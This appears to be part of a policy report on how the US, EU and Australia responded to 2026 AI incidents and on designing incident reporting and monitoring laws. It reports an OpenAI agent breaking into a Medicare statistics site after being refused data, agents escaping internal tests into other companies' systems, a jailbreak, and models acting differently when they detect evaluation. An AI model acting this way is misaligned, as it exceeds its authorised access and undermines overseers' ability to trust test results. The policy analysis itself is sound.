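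What the Act covers is also disputed. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official replied that the law could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. When Hardwareluxx wrote about the case, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

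### An email to Services Australia

At about 4 am on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation and had already failed to get unpublished data from another government body. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read parts of the site's internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

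On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from them that shows how the time before the public announcement on 24 September was spent.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| OpenAI knows but hasn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
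| The news travels from an inbox to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Ministers prepare a public announcement and a taskforce | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

A reporting requirement could have shortened the second stage. If Australia had had New York's 72-hour deadline and the clock had started on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due two weeks before OpenAI sent it. But those states define a reportable incident so narrowly that a break-in to a statistics site, with nobody hurt, would probably not have counted.

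No reporting deadline would have shortened the first stage, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review billions of evaluation and training runs. Requiring companies to check agents' logs while the agents are working would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first read it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the site offline. On 19 September an adviser to the minister responsible asked whether anyone had told the country's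 AI Safety Institute, which had opened early in 2026, and pointed out that "we will get asked when they were advised". The institute heard later that day.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between someone detecting a security flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even the 36 hours in the inbox were longer than the 10 hours he described.

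Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but the government heard nothing formal about the breach until the email arrived about a week later. Altman may not have known about the breach when they met. New York's register will tell officials whom to call at each developer, but in this case the developer needed a contact in the government. OpenAI explained the month's delay as time spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

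Australia had almost no legal power over OpenAI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026) that the country had "no federal oversight of AI models". Australia's computer-crime law forbids unauthorised access, and the taskforce set out to check whether OpenAI had broken it. Government sources thought from the start that it probably had not. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

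On 10 November, 61 days after the email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the taskforce's review and announced that it would legislate. According to a law firm's summary, Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to keep security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly to the government, publish safety frameworks and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical knowledge. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by a model.

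The duty of rapid notification addresses the complaint about OpenAI's delay, and the review also calls for reports of misbehaviour that would not count as an ordinary data breach. But the announcement included no draft bill, compute threshold or starting date, and it did not define "rapidly". In September ministers had planned to introduce a bill on AI standards by the end of the year and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

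The government had set up an Office of AI to design national standards in July, two months before it heard from OpenAI, so the breach did not create this plan. A briefing for the minister on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications, but less than eight weeks later the prime minister announced a regulator.

### Information, power and speed

| | United States | European Union | Australia |
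|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Reported jailbreak of a public model | Agents broke out of internal tests into other companies' systems | Agent broke into a government website during an internal evaluation |
| What the government knew beforehand | Results of weeks of joint testing | A year of developers' safety documents, and private briefings on the attacks | Nothing about the breach for 12 weeks |
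| Legal power | Export controls | AI Act, enforceable since 2 August | None specific to AI developers |
| First formal act | Licence requirement, 12 June | Binding information requests, week of 24 August | Taskforce, 24 September; plan for a law, 10 November |
| Days from trigger to act | 11 at most, if Amazon found the bypass after launch | 33 to 35 from OpenAI's admission; 22 to 24 from the start of the powers | 14 to the taskforce, 61 to the plan for a law |
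| Fit with the problem | Poor: restricted users by nationality | Partial: general questions first, specific ones later | Good on late reporting, but no text yet |
| What followed | Withdrawn after 18 days | More questions; no breach found by the autumn | Bill expected by early 2027 |

The government that knew most about the model acted first, and the one that knew least has still not placed a binding requirement on any company. The details suggest that this is because each government moved about as fast as its legal powers allowed, although a supporter of monitoring would also predict this order. The Commerce Department could send a letter on a Friday evening. The Commission already knew about the attack but had to wait for a date that legislators had fixed two years earlier, and Australia has to pass a law before it can act.

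Information affected the quality of each government's action more than its speed. The Commission's year of contact helped it choose which companies to question. In Washington, the officials who had tested Fable had little say in the order, and the resulting rule targeted the wrong people. Australia's review could recommend requiring prompt reporting because it had a record, with dates, of how slow OpenAI had been.

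California also had a reporting law, but its officials judged that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. The AI Act's wider and vaguer wording let the Commission ask about the attack. Both governments knew about it, so their responses differed because of the text of the two laws.

### Why three cases prove little

The countries' politics differed at least as much as their knowledge. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic. In March the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had sued. The same flaw in a friendlier company's product might have led to a phone call instead of an order. The administration's approach to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that hostility wasn't the whole explanation, though that was a request rather than an order. The EU and Australia were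 dealing with foreign companies, and neither had a domestic model to take off the market.

The events also differed in seriousness. Officials in Washington feared that anyone could obtain a first-rate hacking tool, which is a good reason to act quickly. Australian ministers called the Medicare breach relatively minor and said it had exposed no patient's records. A government that takes two months to respond to a minor breach might need only two days if the breach were serious.

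The counts of days also depend on which events are used. Australia's plan for a law took 144 days if counted from the break-in on 19 June. The American order might have taken weeks if counted from when CAISI first examined the model, and if the taskforce counts as a formal act, Australia was faster than the EU. All three governments eventually acted. A fair test would include governments that heard of a similar incident and did nothing, but these are harder to find because inaction rarely makes the news.

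Speed is a poor measure of success. The fastest response of the three cut off every customer, and the government withdrew it within three weeks. The Commission's slower questions have put little burden on companies, but they had not stopped anything by late November. Groups including The Future Society, joined by two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, also asked for staff who can verify what developers declare about their compute and test results.

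### Hurried and uninformed?

The three cases only partly bear out Whittlestone and Clark's prediction that governments without monitoring would be surprised into hurried, uninformed laws.

The American order was the most hurried and least precise of the three responses. But it was an order, not a law, and it came from a government that had built a testing centre and used it on this model. The main problem was that the people who had the information didn't make the decision, not that the government lacked information. This is closer to another warning in the 2021 paper, that a measurement body might be poorly connected to policymakers.

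Australia fits the first half of the prediction best, because it had little monitoring and a surprise changed its politics within weeks. The second half hasn't come true so far. The government ordered a review across several agencies and took early advice from a parliamentary committee, whose letter of 12 October had already recommended each of the six duties. It has also promised to consult before settling the details. OpenAI and Anthropic told the same parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, so the government did not have to rush the plan through against industry opposition.

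The EU has come closest to the outcome Whittlestone and Clark wanted. It already had a law, documents and contacts when the trouble started, and it responded with questions instead of a ban. A sceptic could reply that the law was itself an early guess, and that because it exempts testing, it may not cover the kind of incident that mattered most in 2026.

Legislators in Washington had also not acted hastily, since they had not passed anything. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Representative Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Bullock told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until capabilities increase and something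 frightens people.

Australia will probably be a better test of the 2021 prediction than any of these. If ministers keep to their timetable, parliament will have a few months to decide which companies count as frontier developers. Piper Alderman lists compute, capability and revenue as possible tests, and officials will have to choose between them without ever having required a developer to report any of them.

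## Can monitoring delay or distort regulation?

Australia will have to write its law with little information about developers, but collecting information first also has risks. Even if monitoring doesn't come too late, politicians may use it as a reason to wait, or accept a weak disclosure law in place of a strict one. Officials may misuse their new powers, and companies may shape what the government learns.

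### Waiting for more evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell present three quotations that treat weak evidence as a reason not to act. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. The researchers also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

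For decades, the tobacco industry tried to delay regulation by paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking, even though its own research had confirmed that harm. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first regulation came in 1966 and required only a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. They don't claim that AI companies have the same motives, and they note that many have published safety frameworks.

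Casper and his co-authors also want more evidence, but they want governments to pass laws that produce it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but is a reason to pass a process rule at once, because process rules supply the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration, risk assessments, reports on compute and incident reports. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. American states have since added several.

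One of their targets was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other scholars, who held that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and his co-authors called its milestones unworkably vague and complained that it did not disclose five writers' ties to industry. The article favoured registries and incident reporting but gave regulators no particular role in them. The two sides now largely agree on monitoring. A year after the article, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which does give regulators a role. It recommends that policymakers require companies to publish information, protect outside researchers who test models, and set up a system for reporting harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, similarly suggests that governments could help scientists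 by obtaining more reports from frontier developers.

Policymakers may disagree about how much evidence a substantive rule needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

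Whether monitoring delays regulation depends partly on what lawmakers count as evidence. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The experts he then appointed also counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. A legislature that accepts such evidence could act on a worrying test result instead of collecting reports for years while it waits for harm to happen.

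Cases in which monitoring itself delayed regulation are hard to find. The demand for evidence delayed audits in California by about two years, but the state had no monitoring law at the time. Britain has tested models since 2023 and has no law on frontier AI, but its ministers might not have passed one even without its testing institute. Still, governments can use the distinction between process and substantive rules only to decide when to start monitoring, not to judge when they have learned enough.

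### Disclosure in exchange for state powers

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which American lawyers call preemption. Weaker federal rules on tobacco displaced states' attempts to respond more forcefully. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of preemption for AI since 2025.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add | Outcome by December 2026 |
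|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Power to enforce most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Power to regulate how companies develop models, for three years | Published safety plans, audits every six months, and fines | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Power to add duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Duties on the same three subjects | In committee |
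| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only laws that protect the public less than the federal one | Wider incident reporting, and audits when AI helps build its successors | Full text not released |

The June draft was the first to offer disclosure in return for limits on state powers. It was stricter than existing state laws in some respects. It would have required audits twice as often as Illinois does and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre, ten times what Congress had allowed it for 2026 (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

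The states would mostly have lost the ability to do more. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left states free to regulate a model once it was released. For three years, California would almost certainly have been unable to require the independent testing during training that Newsom's advisers recommended in November. Saxena reported that the freeze would also have covered California's AB 2013, a law already in force that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

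The federal duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thinks even that is too long for states to wait. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he told a panel on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as described in published accounts, has no such time limit. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas the bill covers. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, or states' own purchasing. Because it covers only "new" obligations, it might spare the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed, but it would probably stop those states from adding to them in the same areas.

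Industry's case for preemption is that companies need one set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count covers every kind of AI law, from deepfakes to hiring. Only three states have laws on frontier developers, and those laws copy much of their text from one another. The article also cites CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

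Winter and Bullock also want the federal government to take the lead eventually. They regard state transparency laws as a second-best substitute for a national one, but they think Congress should decide on its own rules before it overrides the states'. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if it blocked state rules without replacing them, the gap would probably last for years. They consider a bill that swaps state transparency rules for federal ones normal and realistic. However, such a swap protects only the rules that exist when Congress votes. If the federal rules later prove too weak, states can't strengthen them and Congress may not get round to it.

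Trahan's November rewrite would address this with "floor preemption", under which states could go further than the federal law but not fall short of it. Someone would have to decide which state laws go further. Suppose federal law required reports of all serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state required them within 24 hours but only when someone died. The state's deadline is stricter but its coverage is narrower, so a company could plausibly argue that the state law is preempted. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will hold large majorities in both chambers from January, but with 56 senators they would still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill.

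A state can replace a strict law with a disclosure law even without preemption, as Colorado did. Its 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of care on companies whose systems make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC complained that the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements.

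Opponents of regulation sometimes oppose disclosure requirements too. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have mainly required large developers to provide public safety plans and incident reports, and a House committee passed it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

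The objection that monitoring can replace regulation has the most evidence behind it, because Colorado has already made that substitution and members of Congress have drafted terms for doing so nationally. But the objection applies mainly to preemption, since a federal reporting law that let states go further would not cause the problem.

### Powers that officials might misuse

A government with more capacity to regulate may regulate too much. Winter and Bullock accept that officials with this capacity may imagine problems to use it on. To guard against this, they rely on mild measures and on supervision by elected bodies (in the United States, Congress and the White House).

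The second half of that reply looks weaker after 2026. The White House did supervise CAISI, removing a director after four days and stopping the centre from publishing its assessments. A president's supervision can keep an agency from exceeding its powers, but Congress or a court would have to protect people from the president.

The clearest example of officials extending a reporting duty is China's filing system, which grew into something close to a licence. The risk of such an extension is greatest where courts are weak or the law lets an agency reject a filing.

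Casper and colleagues respond to the related worry that process rules gradually lead to heavier ones. They argue that if this happens, it will be because the information those rules produced persuaded policymakers, and a democratic society shouldn't need protection from its own access to information. This is a good reply if the public can read the information, but if only an agency sees it, voters can't tell whether the evidence or the agency's own ambitions led to a new rule.

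Another objection is that agencies are less democratic than legislatures. They can change rules faster partly because fewer people have a say. Winter and Bullock concede this, but think an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as the emergency takeover of AI development that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. They are less confident in that forecast than he is, so they are defending a modest loss of accountability by comparing it with an extreme case. A simpler defence of reporting is that a legislature can write the duty to report into a statute and leave the agency only the details. Most of the conflict with democracy therefore comes from letting agencies decide whom a law covers.

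Winter and Bullock take deliberate abuse most seriously, so they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet officials might need the same powers in a real emergency. They suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that standard tests show will refuse illegal orders.

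That would restrain officials who use AI, but not officials who hold damaging information about an AI company. A government in a quarrel with a developer could justify a restriction with the worst result from a confidential test, while keeping competitors' similar results secret. Winter and Bullock judge it "quite unlikely" that skill at testing models would contribute to bad outcomes, but they offer no evidence for this. They also expect a better-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency. In June the United States imposed a blunt nationality rule on a model it had helped to test, so information alone did not prevent a heavy-handed response in that case.

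The FRONTIER Act has a more concrete safeguard. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a company that received an emergency order restricting its model could ask for a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order, and these orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, if the danger officials saw in Fable 5 had met that definition, they could not have used export controls to avoid a hearing. The bill would also give the government much stronger enforcement power, since a company that broke an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

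### What companies and models don't show

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and they decide what to document. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems, but Casper and colleagues note that it never published a report on how its technical and management choices had led to them.

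Companies may also avoid creating records. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, because opponents in court can use an engineer's worried email as proof that the company knew of the danger. A duty to hand over results could make companies more reluctant to keep records, as Mulani and Whittlestone feared. Casper and colleagues propose making the records compulsory and letting courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that a thin risk assessment would count against it. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed allowed this in early 2025.

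Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, and a simple test will confirm that it has stopped. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or worse character, which is much harder to detect. One study that Casper and colleagues cite found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability, so a government that relied on them could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

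Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. If models behave differently during tests, the results might underestimate the harm they would do after release. A regulator could compare test results with logs of real use, but only if it has access to the logs.

A long run of reassuring reports can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect engineers' warnings. If California's first annual report shows no critical safety incidents, one reason may be that the law counts so few events.

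Good measurements are useless if they don't reach the people who write the rules, as Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021. California comes close to this failure because its Department of Technology can review who the law should cover without consulting the confidential reports that Cal OES receives.

### Reports that nobody else can read

A detailed safety report may describe how a company protects its model's weights and which safeguards its own testers defeated, information that a thief or a rival would value highly. OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed in their comments on the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 that the government had to handle the reports securely.

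Winter and Bullock think state governments generally can't do this, and that detailed reports are of limited use to a single state anyway. They would leave reporting to the federal government and have states require publication. California and New York instead require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. These can be short, which limits both what a leak would reveal and what officials can learn.

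Keeping reports secret protects companies, but it also protects officials' decisions from criticism. The Hugging Face attack was already public, which is the only reason legislators could question Cal OES about its finding that the attack "did not meet the threshold." If OpenAI had reported it in confidence and Cal OES had reached the same conclusion, nobody else would have known about the gap in the law.

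The oil industry's history suggests that publishing monitoring results can help people outside government check a company's claims. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. A confidential report would have informed officials, but voters and independent scientists would still have heard only the company's public version.

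Casper and colleagues recommend sending the full document to the government and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed. This deals with most of the objection if someone outside the company checks what was removed. In California an investigator could make that check, because companies must keep the full text.

### Designing monitoring so that it leads somewhere

Governments have adopted some of the measures that would answer these objections, though few in full.

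| Objection | Measure | In law by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Fixed dates for reviewing the rules | Partly. California must review its definitions every year, but legislators don't have to act |
| Delay | Rules triggered by set findings | Partly. The EU's main trigger is compute, and California enforces triggers that companies write |
| Substitution | Federal minimum that states can exceed | No. Trahan has proposed it |
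| Overreach | Hearings and court review for emergency orders | Not for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would add them |
| Distortion | Independent audits | Illinois from 2028. The EU's voluntary code asks for outside evaluators |
| Secrecy | Published summaries | Partly. Annual reports are due in California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but California's will leave out internal-use summaries |

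Rules that take effect only when a specified event happens, which Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments, deal most directly with delay. A legislature could decide now that if independent testers find that a model gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon, its developer must not release it until an auditor confirms that the safeguards work. People who disagree about whether a model will do this in 2027 or 2040 could still agree on the response. Politicians would not have to draft a law after the test, when companies have billions of dollars at stake.

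AI companies already use such rules internally. In February 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain certain weapons, and the company warned that its next model might reach that point. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The safeguards took effect before anyone had proved the danger, as supporters of early action want, but Anthropic itself wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results.

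California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force, though companies can still rewrite their frameworks. In the EU, the automatic trigger is compute, and the Commission must decide case by case whether to act on test results.

If legislators set the legal trigger for blocking a release too low, it could stop nearly every release, which was Anthropic's complaint about the standard the government applied to Fable 5. Developers would also have a strong reason to withhold models from testers if a bad result would block release. British and American testers depend on voluntary access, so legislators would have to give them a right to test before making their findings binding.

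Legislators also have to decide what happens if they take no further action. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the freeze on state laws and the federal audits would have expired together after three years, so if Congress had deadlocked, power would have returned to the states but the audits would have ended. Congress could instead make the reporting duties permanent and have a stricter rule start on a fixed date unless both chambers voted to stop it. Companies would then have a reason to supply good evidence quickly, because they would need it to argue against the rule.
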